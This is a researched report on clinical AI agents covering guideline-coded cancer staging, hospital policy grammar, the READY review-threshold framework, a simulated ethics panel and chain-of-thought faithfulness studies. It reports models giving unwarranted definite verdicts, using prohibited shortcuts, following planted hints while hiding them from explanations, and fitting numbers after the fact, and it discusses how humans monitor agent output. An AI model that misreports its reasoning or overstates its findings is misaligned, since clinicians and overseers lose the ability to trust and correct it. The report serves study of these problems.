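Even the best setup got more than two-thirds of stages wrong, mainly because the small models misread the records. Hao and colleagues tested much larger models on a sample of the same cases, and the best of them, Qwen3.5-397B, staged 61% of the Chinese cases correctly without any rules. LCAgent, which computes the stage in code, raised this to 66%, and raised GPT-5.2 from 36% to 48%. Code can help large models too, but a hospital would probably gain more from a model that reads records more accurately. LCAgent was less helpful than its designers suggest. When Qwen3.5-397B used it on English records, the agreement score for treatment plans fell from 39 to 13.

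Lu and colleagues describe the LungCURE reference plans as the ones the treating clinicians actually wrote, but Hao and colleagues say senior clinicians wrote them for the dataset, strictly following the NCCN and CSCO guidelines. If Hao and colleagues are right, a system whose rules come from the same guidelines has an advantage, and its score measures how well it follows the guidelines, which may differ from what good doctors do.

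### When more reasoning helped and when it did not

The main evidence for the claim in the paper's title is a test of scenario selection. Lu and colleagues gave a language model the completed form and the correct stage, then asked it to choose among the nine scenarios with increasing amounts of help. They compared its choices with scenarios that a simple keyword program had extracted from the reference plans.

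| How the scenario was chosen | Exact scenario | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| With the entry rules, word for word | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| With nine worked examples as well | 35.4% | 93.3% |
| With five attempts combined | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| Code | 79.9% | 94.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the model find the right broad group as often as the code did. The reasoning did not help it choose within the group, and the worked examples made that choice much worse. The gap between the code and the model was widest for patients with distant spread, where the code was right in 86.8% of cases and the model in at most 52.1%. Several scenarios overlap for these patients, so the answer often depends on applying the conditions in the right order, which is easy for code.

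The code did well only when it received the form. When the researchers replaced the form with a free-text summary and let the model estimate the stage, the same code picked the right scenario in 24.7% of cases, down from 67.0% for the full system. In another test, using the form improved plan agreement by 9.0 points on average, and computing the stage in code improved it by 2.1. Showing the model the guidelines for all nine scenarios instead of the selected one lowered agreement by 15.7 points. Much of MedDEx's advantage therefore comes from asking the model for specific facts and then showing it only the relevant text.

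More reasoning can help a model read the patient record. In *Deep reflective reasoning in interdependence constrained structured data extraction from clinical notes* (2026), a model that repeatedly rechecked its answers identified a laboratory staining pattern correctly in 92.7% of cases, up from 87.0%. This fits MedDEx's design, in which the model interprets language and code applies the rules.

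The results also do not mean that large reasoning models give bad advice. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) compared GPT-5-Thinking with the specialist team at a Croatian hospital on 100 consecutive cases. Two oncologists from other hospitals graded the advice out of 5 without being told its source. The model averaged 4.90 in the first 50 cases and 4.79 in the second 50, while the team scored 4.14 and 4.34. These figures are not quite comparable, because the model's score averages three grades and the team received a single overall grade. On overall usefulness, the model led by only 4.50 to 4.34 in the second 50 cases. Still, the model achieved these scores without any rule code, and Lu and colleagues list their use of small models as a limitation.

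### Putting a hospital policy into a grammar

MedDEx's rules select a treatment scenario, but they do not cover who may prescribe the drug, who must sign the order or what happens if nobody signs. An agent working in a hospital needs rules for these too. Political scientists break such rules into parts using the institutional grammar, a method Crawford and Ostrom introduced in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) describes a revised version with six parts.

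One example of a policy is "The patient's nurse must call the on-call doctor within 15 minutes if the patient becomes unstable, or the charge nurse will file an incident report."

| Part of the grammar | Question | In this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | The patient's nurse |
| Deontic | May, must or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Does what? | Call |
| Object | To whom or what? | The on-call doctor |
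| Context | When? | Within 15 minutes of the patient becoming unstable |
| Or else | Or else what? | The charge nurse files an incident report |

Only the actor, the action and the context are essential. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) explains how the other parts distinguish three kinds of statement. "Nurses call the doctor when a patient becomes unstable" is a shared strategy. Adding "must" makes it a norm, and adding a consequence makes it a rule. In a hospital, these correspond roughly to working habits, professional duties and enforced policies. The boundaries are not sharp, though. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that, except in routine behaviour, one can always assume some "or else", even if nobody states it.

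Filling in the table can expose gaps before an agent runs into them. For example, a policy that reads only "inform the on-call doctor" has no actor, so the nurse may assume the agent has called while the agent leaves the call to the nurse. If the hospital gives the task to the agent, it must also change the consequence for failing to call. An incident report may make a nurse more careful next time, but an agent will behave the same way until someone changes it or lowers its autonomy level.

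### Where the translation fails

"Unstable" is the hardest word in the sample policy for a computer to apply. Frantz and Siddiki distinguish rules about conduct from statements that define things, and this policy needs both a rule about conduct and a definition of "unstable". A program can apply numerical cutoffs like ClinGuard's, but they may miss a patient who is grey and confused with a blood pressure just above the cutoff, even though an experienced nurse would call the doctor.

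Researchers who only want to analyse rules can leave such conditions in their original wording. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* (2026), which applies the grammar to rules for infrastructure, does this while systematically coding the actors, duties, actions and objects. A hospital writing rules for an agent can't leave the conditions in prose, because the code has to test them.

MedDEx avoids much of this difficulty because cancer specialists had already defined stages by tumour size in centimetres and by groups of lymph nodes. But radiologists often write that a spot on the liver is "suspicious". MedDEx's code ignores uncertain findings, so it would treat a patient with such a spot as having no distant spread. LCAgent also lists the stages that would apply if those findings turned out to be cancer, which is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy.

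Policies can also conflict. Suppose a patient has an infection that requires a single room, but the falls policy requires a bed in view of the nurses' station, where there are no single rooms. Nurses resolve this kind of conflict several times a week, perhaps by leaving a door open and checking more often. Code needs an order of priority, and if the hospital doesn't set one, the programmer will set it by choosing which rule runs first.

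Some exceptions are justified but hard to list in advance. *Clinical laboratory diagnostic stewardship as boundary infrastructure*, a 2026 interview study at two Chinese hospitals, found that staff opposed software that would block all repeat blood tests, because a repeat can be clinically necessary. They preferred a screen that shows the previous result, its age and the reason for the rule, and lets the doctor override the rule with a documented explanation.

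A rule that works in one hospital may not suit another. *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Large Language Models to Improve Their Performance on Radiation Oncology* (2025) notes that cancer treatment can depend on the patient's condition, the doctor's prescribing habits and the hospital's resources, and that several options may be acceptable for the same patient. *Explaining institutional variation in healthcare service quality*, a study of South African public hospitals, points out that hospitals can apply the same regulations differently and still formally comply. A vendor that reuses one hospital's rules at another may unknowingly copy local habits.

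Routines that nobody wrote down are the easiest to miss. McGinnis distinguishes written rules from the rules people use, and according to *IG Parser* (2025), the grammar can express spoken agreements and observed behaviour as well as written law. But someone has to spend time on the ward to find these routines. Old records are a poor substitute because they also reflect the design of the software. A clinician in the Chinese study said, "The large panel is one click and the thoughtful choice is ten clicks." A developer who derived rules from that hospital's past orders would conclude that doctors preferred the large panel.

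### Explicit rules or clinical judgement

Supporters of explicit rules value predictability, because two patients with the same recorded facts get the same answer whichever doctor is on duty. Staff can read a rule before it affects anyone, test it on old cases and correct it for every ward at once. Clinical judgement is harder to inspect and can hide inconsistency. According to the Croatian study, not all specialist teams' decisions follow guidelines or serve the patient's best interests.

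The opposing view is that good care depends on knowledge no rule set contains. Guideline writers have typical patients in mind, while a doctor may be treating someone with failing kidneys who lives alone and would rather have six good months than a year of side effects. None of MedDEx's nine entry conditions covers what the patient wants. Adding a field for this would help, but someone would still have to talk to the patient, whose answer might change during the conversation.

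If clinicians rarely have good reason to depart from a guideline, an agent that follows it will usually be right, and staff can concentrate on the exceptions. The lung cancer studies don't show how often clinicians have good reason to depart. The Croatian researchers did not count how many departures were justified, and LungCURE's reference plans follow the guidelines by design. A system could therefore score perfectly on LungCURE and still give the wrong advice to every patient whose doctor would have been right to depart from the guideline.

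A hospital could measure this itself by requiring a reason for each override and asking clinicians who were not involved to judge a sample. Counting overrides would not be enough, because a low number could mean that the rules are good or that staff have stopped questioning them. The reviewers would also need to examine cases where nobody overrode the rule. If they find that departures from a rule are rarely justified, the hospital could have code apply it automatically, as it might when computing a stage from confirmed findings. The hospital should show the rule to the doctor as advice if justified departures are common.

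## READY: deciding which results a person must check

An agent saves clinicians little time if they check everything it produces, but if they check nothing, all its errors reach patients or their records. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026), by a team mainly at Scale AI, proposes a way to decide which results a person must check. After the agent finishes a piece of work, a fixed rule either accepts the result or sends it to a person. An organisation picks the cheapest rule that meets its reliability target, then tests that rule on cases that were not used to choose it.

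### Auditing old patient records

The framework's example is retrospective clinical audit, in which someone reads a patient's record to find out what happened or whether staff followed a standard. The cases come from the benchmark in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which applies each of 25 kinds of audit question to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, the research database that ClinGuard's designers also used.

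One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must establish the patient's usual level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It must also find out when the scan took place, which can be hours after the doctor ordered it, and look at every creatinine result in the next 48 hours. It then gives one of four verdicts:

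- Yes: a result was at least 0.3 mg/dL above the usual level, or at least 1.5 times that level.
- No: there were at least two results and neither showed such a rise.
- Lack of data: for example, the only result was normal, so a later peak is possible.
- Medically ambiguous: for example, the patient is on long-term dialysis, so creatinine does not reflect how their own kidneys are working.

The 16 systems tested, each a language model with the software that runs it, gave the correct verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. They answered too readily, giving a yes or no in 21% to 55% of the cases where the record could not settle the question. They declined to answer in 7% to 17% of the cases where it could.

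### A correct verdict from bad work

An agent can reach the right verdict by luck or by a shortcut that would fail on other patients. For each question, clinicians therefore listed steps the agent must take and shortcuts it must avoid, such as using the time of an order as the time of the scan. Under a stricter definition of success, which requires a correct verdict and no prohibited shortcut, the systems scored 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points lower.

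One patient had liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested the fluid for infection. The correct verdict was "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and seven of those stated that infection had been ruled out. The three systems that chose the correct verdict documented none of the required steps. A hospital that scored only verdicts would have rated those three best on this case.

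Three AI systems set the answer key by voting on the correct verdict for each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. In a sample check, clinicians agreed with the vote in 64 of 70 cases. But two of the voting models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested, which weakens the key. GPT-5.5 also graded the shortcuts. It came first on accuracy and lost the fewest points for shortcuts, but because of its roles in voting and grading, its lead is the least certain result in the study.

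### Choosing the cutoff

Each agent's report includes its confidence in the verdict, as a percentage. The rule is a single cutoff. The hospital accepts results at or above it, and a clinician reviews the rest. The reliability of the agent and the reviewers together is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of results accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of escalated results that are correct after review. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review times the share of cases escalated. A review usually costs far more than running the agent, so the acceptable cutoff that escalates the fewest cases is the cheapest.

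Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the 750 cases in half and used the first half to choose a cutoff for each system. Their main target was 76% reliability, but they chose cutoffs that reached 81% on the first half, because a cutoff tuned to one set of cases usually does worse on another. In the main analysis, they required only a correct verdict for success. They had no reviewers, so they assumed that 90% of escalated cases would be correct after review.

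With a target of 76%, up to one audit in four could be wrong, which few hospitals would accept. A target of 85% would require every system to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. The assumption about reviewers makes any target above 90% impossible to meet.

### Testing the frozen cutoff

The team then froze each cutoff and applied it to the other 375 cases. To qualify, a system needed an average above the target and a one-sided 95% confidence interval with a lower end of at least 76%, since a good average alone can be luck.

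This calculation for Claude Sonnet 5 is partly reconstructed from the published figures. The hospital would accept 264 of the 375 audits, of which about 221 (83.7%) were correct. With that many cases, the true proportion could plausibly be as low as 79.5%. The other 29.6% would go to reviewers, who are assumed to get 90% right. The lower bound on overall accuracy is therefore 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90%, or 82.6%, which is high enough for Sonnet 5 to qualify.

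| System | Correct without review (first half) | Sent to a reviewer | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Lowest reviewer success at which it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
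| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person. It used only five confidence values, so no cutoff separated its good answers from its bad ones well enough. GLM-5.2 was as accurate as the leaders and needed the least review, but it did not qualify because its lower bound fell below the target. Better reviewers could not have helped it qualify, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases.

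Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a worse predictor of its mistakes. Given one correct and one incorrect audit, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the benchmark, an audit cost $0.92 with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4. If a clinician's review cost $20, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-5.4 would be more expensive overall, at $8.57 per case compared with $6.84 for Sonnet 5.

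Neither signal is strong. Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule that always sent "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous" verdicts to a person and used the confidence cutoff for the rest. They expected this rule to waste reviewers' time, but it needed a person to review slightly fewer cases than the cutoff alone did (48.9% against 53.0%, averaged over all systems and targets). A hospital could reasonably use both kinds of information.

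Under the stricter definition of success, which also counts a prohibited shortcut as a failure, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, people had to review 41.6% of cases for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4. The paper's text says that neither model could be deployed under this definition, but its table shows that both qualify.

### How many errors remain

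A hospital will probably care more about how many errors get through than about overall reliability. The calculation has two parts:

remaining error = accepted share × its error rate + escalated share × its error rate × share of errors reviewers miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital escalates 30% of an agent's results to reviewers and accepts the rest. 3% of the accepted results and 25% of the escalated ones are wrong. Reviewers correct 80% of the errors in the escalated results and never change a correct result to a wrong one. The share of all results that are still wrong after review is 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 25% × 20%, which is 2.1% + 1.5%, or 3.6%.

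| Errors reviewers catch | Remaining error, all results |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 5.1% |
| 45% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 8.1% |
| 0% | 9.6% |

Even perfect reviewers can't bring the total error rate below 2.1%, because they never see the accepted results. Errors in accepted results are much more common in the audit example. About 16% of the Sonnet 5 audits that nobody would check were wrong, and these errors amount to 11.5% of all audits. Under the 90% assumption, errors remaining in reviewed cases would add only another 3%. At this cutoff, a hospital would gain more from a better agent or a better confidence signal than from better reviewers.

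### What a clean record proves

The 3% error rate for accepted results in the illustration would have to come from a test. Even if a hospital checks 100 accepted results and finds no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. An agent that is wrong in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an agent has no failures in n independent cases, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An agent with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n cases without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact method that Chatrath and colleagues use for accepted cases gives nearly the same answer when there are no failures.

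If no failures occur among the accepted cases, 100 cases therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 3%, 300 cases below 1%, and 3,000 cases below 0.1%. If the hospital accepts 70% of results, it needs about 143 cases in total to get 100 accepted ones. One failure in 300 accepted cases raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The cases must be independent, so running an agent ten times on each of 30 patients does not count as 300 cases. Someone also has to check every case thoroughly, because an error that the checker misses is counted as a success. The rule treats all failures alike, and a test of 300 cases would probably miss a fatal mistake that an agent makes once in 2,000. Where such mistakes are possible, the framework allows a separate limit on serious harm, though the audit example did not use one.

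### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The assumption that 90% of escalated cases end up correct is optimistic, judging by the benchmark's data. When two clinicians independently judged the same 25 cases, they agreed on 80% of the verdicts. Whenever they disagreed, at least one was wrong, so their average accuracy was at most 90%. Escalated cases are also likely to be harder than average. Based on the published figures, about 45% of the audits that Sonnet 5 would escalate were wrong. To reach 90% accuracy, reviewers would have to correct about 78% of those errors without introducing new ones.

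Experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a lot to ask. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the planted errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

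*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment that found a larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If hospital reviewers caught 19.8% or 45.5% of errors, the remaining error in the illustration would be about 8.1% or 6.2%, respectively, compared with 9.6% without review.

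The bias is probably stronger when the answer is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is difficult to verify independently, and that explanations do not reliably help. An audit that draws on three years of notes is much harder to verify than a single X-ray.

Not all the evidence points this way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this comparison did not measure how often they noticed the chatbot's mistakes, which a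 hospital relying on reviewers needs to know.

The planted-error experiments may also be too pessimistic about escalated cases. A doctor who reads a recommendation has no particular reason to doubt it, whereas an escalated case comes with a warning that the agent was unsure. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement depends on the other models detecting the error. In the Charité experiment, the document that misled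 the agent often misled a second model too.

### Responsible for work they did not do

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees welcomed help with scheduling, documentation and referrals, but most expected to keep checking the results. One nurse said, "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts." The researchers call this "second-order workload", the work of supervising a system that does the original task.

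The interviewees also expected to remain responsible. A doctor said they could not blame the AI when something went wrong, because they would still be dealing with the patient. Nurses likewise said that patients would bring complaints to them. One nurse worried about being unable to stop thinking about work after a shift while the agent kept running in the background. These are mostly expectations rather than experiences, and the participants had volunteered.

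Their concerns still expose a gap in the cost formula, which counts a clinician's time only for escalated cases. A nurse who is also responsible for the accepted results may check some of them anyway, or at least worry about them. If a hospital wants staff to leave accepted results alone, it has to state in writing who is responsible for them, because otherwise staff may still spend the time the formula counts as saved.

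According to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, the Stanford-led study of 20 people who develop, study or use health care AI in the United States, selective acceptance was hardly happening in clinical care in late 2025. Vendors advertised autonomous agents, but the systems in use ran under near-total human oversight. One participant called them "0% autonomous". Another described a tool that cuts the time a clinician spends programming a brain stimulator from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews every setting before it takes effect.

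The researchers argue that oversight persists because of liability and regulation as well as technical limits. Under American malpractice law, a doctor can be blamed both for following bad AI advice and for ignoring good advice. They think the word "agentic" makes this worse because developers can say they sell only a tool while hospitals point to the developers' promises of autonomy, which leaves the clinician with the blame. They also note that benchmarks reward abilities that hospitals will not let the systems use. If they are right, hospitals will not stop reviewing results just because the confidence cutoff improves.

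### Measuring the reviewers

Full review is also unproven, and it leaves reviewers less time for each result. Selective review lets reviewers focus on the results most likely to be wrong, and a hospital can measure whether it works.

If a hospital records whether each reviewed case ends up correct, the framework uses the real outcomes instead of the assumed 90%. Until then, the last column of the table above gives the minimum standard for reviewers. In the benchmark's sample check, clinicians agreed with the answer key in only 18 of the 24 cases on which the three voting models had split two to one. If reviewers got 75% of escalated cases right, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at its cutoff, but GPT-5.4 would not.

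A hospital can measure the catch rate by mixing known errors into the review queue and removing them before they can reach a patient's chart. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, with a lower 95% confidence bound of about 70%. A cautious hospital would plan with 70%, which raises the remaining error in the illustration from 3.6% to 4.35%. It should also count how often reviewers overturn correct results. More than half of the audits that Sonnet 5 would escalate were already correct, so reviewers would face many false alarms, as they would with the Charité's checks.

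Accepted results need checking as well. A clinician could review a random sample of them without seeing the agent's verdict, so that the hospital can estimate the error rate for work nobody else checks. The hospital could review every result at first and a smaller share as evidence accumulates, as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal does with staged physician review. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test whenever the model, its tools or the patient population changes materially, and they forbid adjusting a failed cutoff and retesting it on the same cases.

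This is easiest when the agent's work ends in a report. If an agent messages patients or changes doses as it works, a review at the end can come too late. Stopping the agent midway also changes what it does next, so a hospital can't test different cutoffs on saved runs and would have to run the agent under each review rule. The framework covers such agents in principle, but Chatrath and colleagues have not yet tested it on one.

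## ADEPT: a recorded debate among simulated ethics advisers

ADEPT, a 2025 prototype from the University of Oxford, has a language model argue a decision, such as who gets the last ventilator, from several ethical standpoints and then vote. Doctors who agree on every fact may still disagree about such a decision, whereas an audit question, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan, has a right answer, at least in principle. ADEPT stores a written justification for every vote, so a reviewer can ask whether the logged reason is the one that produced the decision.

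### What a hospital ethics committee does

Hospitals take disputes about values to an ethics committee. According to the AMA's *10.7 Ethics Committees in Health Care Institutions* (2022), these committees advise patients, families and doctors on individual cases, and many also teach staff and help write policy. The AMA says that nobody should have to accept a committee's recommendation, but that a doctor who departs from it should explain why. A committee at a religious hospital must also make clear to patients that the hospital's principles will inform its advice.

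Many disputes arise because principles conflict. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) lists the four that medical ethics relies on: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's choices, and justice. The patient's choice often takes precedence, but it can't determine who gets a ventilator when several patients want the same one.

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), which introduces ADEPT, argues that ethics committees are slow, short of resources and often poor at documenting their work. A committee also hears each case with only one set of members, so nobody finds out what a different set would have advised. A simulated panel can hear the same case again with different members.

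### Six personas and 32 ventilators

Every member of an ADEPT panel is the same language model with different instructions. The instructions give each persona a guiding principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding, and arguments it must avoid. The deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and may not trade one person's rights for another's gain. The consequentialist judges acts only by their results, and may not treat a right as decisive in itself. Other personas represent a role, such as an intensive-care nurse. Each persona makes an opening statement, replies to the others, and votes in secret. A program saves every prompt, speech, vote, and justification.

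In Zohny's test case, an invented health region in England expects 58 patients who need a ventilator within 72 hours, and it has 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules:

- Reallocation: patients with the best short-term prognosis get ventilators, and a triage committee may move a machine from someone who gets worse.
- Tie-break lottery: prognosis decides, but patients who tie for the last ventilator enter a lottery. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
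- One-time allocation: prognosis decides once, and nobody loses a ventilator so that another patient can have it.
- Priority for essential workers: the same as reallocation, with an extra point for certain workers.

On the first panel, the disability-rights advocate objected that existing impairments inflate the prognosis scores, so disabled patients would look sicker than they are. The Catholic bioethicist argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another makes the first patient's death a means of saving the second. The consequentialist estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people. The nurse also favoured reallocation, and answered the care ethicist's worry about trust by saying that families also lose trust when a patient dies in the emergency department while someone with almost no chance of survival is on a ventilator. The panel chose the lottery by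 four votes to two.

Prognosis would still decide almost every case under the panel's chosen rule, using the scores that the advocate considered unfair, so calling it a "lottery" is an overstatement. Several personas also backed the rule because they thought it prohibited reallocating ventilators, but its text doesn't mention withdrawing them. A health board would have to settle whether reallocation is allowed before adopting the rule.

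### What changed when the panel changed

Zohny then replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal arbiter, and ran the debate again.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-time allocation |
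| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not on the panel |
| Deontologist | Not on the panel | One-time allocation |
| Legal arbiter | Not on the panel | Lottery |

The lottery won four to two again, but with different supporters. The legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else, and Zohny thinks this probably swayed the nurse and the consequentialist. The paper's abstract says all four continuing personas changed their positions, but only three did, judging by their votes.

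Each panel met only once, so chance could explain some of these changes. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this kind of variation in a simulated surgical department of seven agents. The agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, using the same case reports in every run. When the agent chairing the discussion had no persona, all three runs reached the same decision in only half the cases.

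Personas had a large effect in the same experiment. The chair chose to operate immediately in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with an autocratic one and 2% with an avoidant one. The deputy's instructions changed to match the chair's. Surgery was still the plan in at least 88% of decisions, so the personas mainly changed its timing. ADEPT's new members therefore plausibly mattered, but Zohny would have to run each panel many times to show it.

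The lottery's two wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one model wrote all the speeches. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compared how people and language models choose between two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of behaviour such as heavy drinking. Among the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other patient. Language models that reason before answering did so 9.4% of the time, and those that don't did so 24.7% of the time, with most choosing at random. If ADEPT's model also prefers chance when patients are otherwise equal, the lottery could win whoever is on the panel.

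A hospital can't simply correct for such a preference, because the preference varies from case to case. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave older models pairs of patients who differed in age, health or drinking. The models rarely chose to flip a coin, even when they could. Neither study shows which choice is right. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus that a patient's behaviour should count against them.

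ADEPT's debates ran on the May 2025 version of OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a first analysis of the transcripts, and Zohny checked and corrected that analysis. Forkast reports that OpenAI will end outside software's access to o3 on 11 December 2026 and replace it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The code and transcripts are public, but anyone who repeats the debates after that date will have to use a different model.

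### When a logged reason is the real reason

The consequentialist persona changed both its vote and its estimates between the two debates. In the first, it estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than rules without it. In the second, it estimated that the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%. If both figures refer to the scenario's 58 patients, the estimated benefit of reallocation fell from at least six lives to about one. The persona also credited the lottery with about 75 quality-adjusted life-years from public trust, fewer lawsuits and better staff retention, but gave no data for this figure. Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient".

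Perhaps the legal argument changed the result and the model then produced numbers to fit. Random variation or the model's bias toward lotteries could also explain the change. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, because it contains only what the model wrote, not how the model arrived at it. Zohny suggests also saving the reasoning text the model generates before each speech, but that text can be misleading too.

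A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) requires a faithful reason to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the result. The reason doesn't have to report every internal calculation. Suppose an agent advises against an operation because of the patient's poor kidney function. If it would have given the same advice had the patient's kidneys been healthy, the stated reason made no difference. If the patient's age also affected the advice and the agent left it out, the reason is incomplete.

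The faithfulness of an agent's explanation is separate from the accuracy of its advice. An agent can give good advice but cite a reason that played no part in it, or give bad advice and correctly report the cause of its mistake. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that researchers can use a checklist to verify what an explanation contains, but not why the model wrote it. To find out why, they have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

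Many developers skip this step. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on that text as an account of how the model works. The count is approximate because they used GPT-4o to classify the papers. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Collaco, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) found nine health care agent systems with built-in explanations. All nine gave their explanations as text, and no study reported prospective use of its system in patient care.

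### Experiments on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each question, the models gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Removing the quoted words changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

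They also added a false hint, such as a line saying option B was correct. The models chose the wrong answer named in the hint in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen a medical argument and no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

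The hint test is the stronger evidence. Blanking out one clue can leave the answer unchanged even if the model used that clue, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray probably still has pneumonia if the question omits the cough. The 10% figure therefore probably understates how many of the stated reasons mattered.

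Similar caution applies to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which tested six mostly small or older models on 150 exam questions. The researchers removed each medical concept a model had cited and asked again, and only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. In one question about a newborn, the model cited the baby's facial features and a heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

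The concepts a model cited mattered less often when its answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. However, easy questions may contain more spare clues, and a model that is unsure may change its answer whatever the researchers remove. One of the six models gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs on the unaltered questions.

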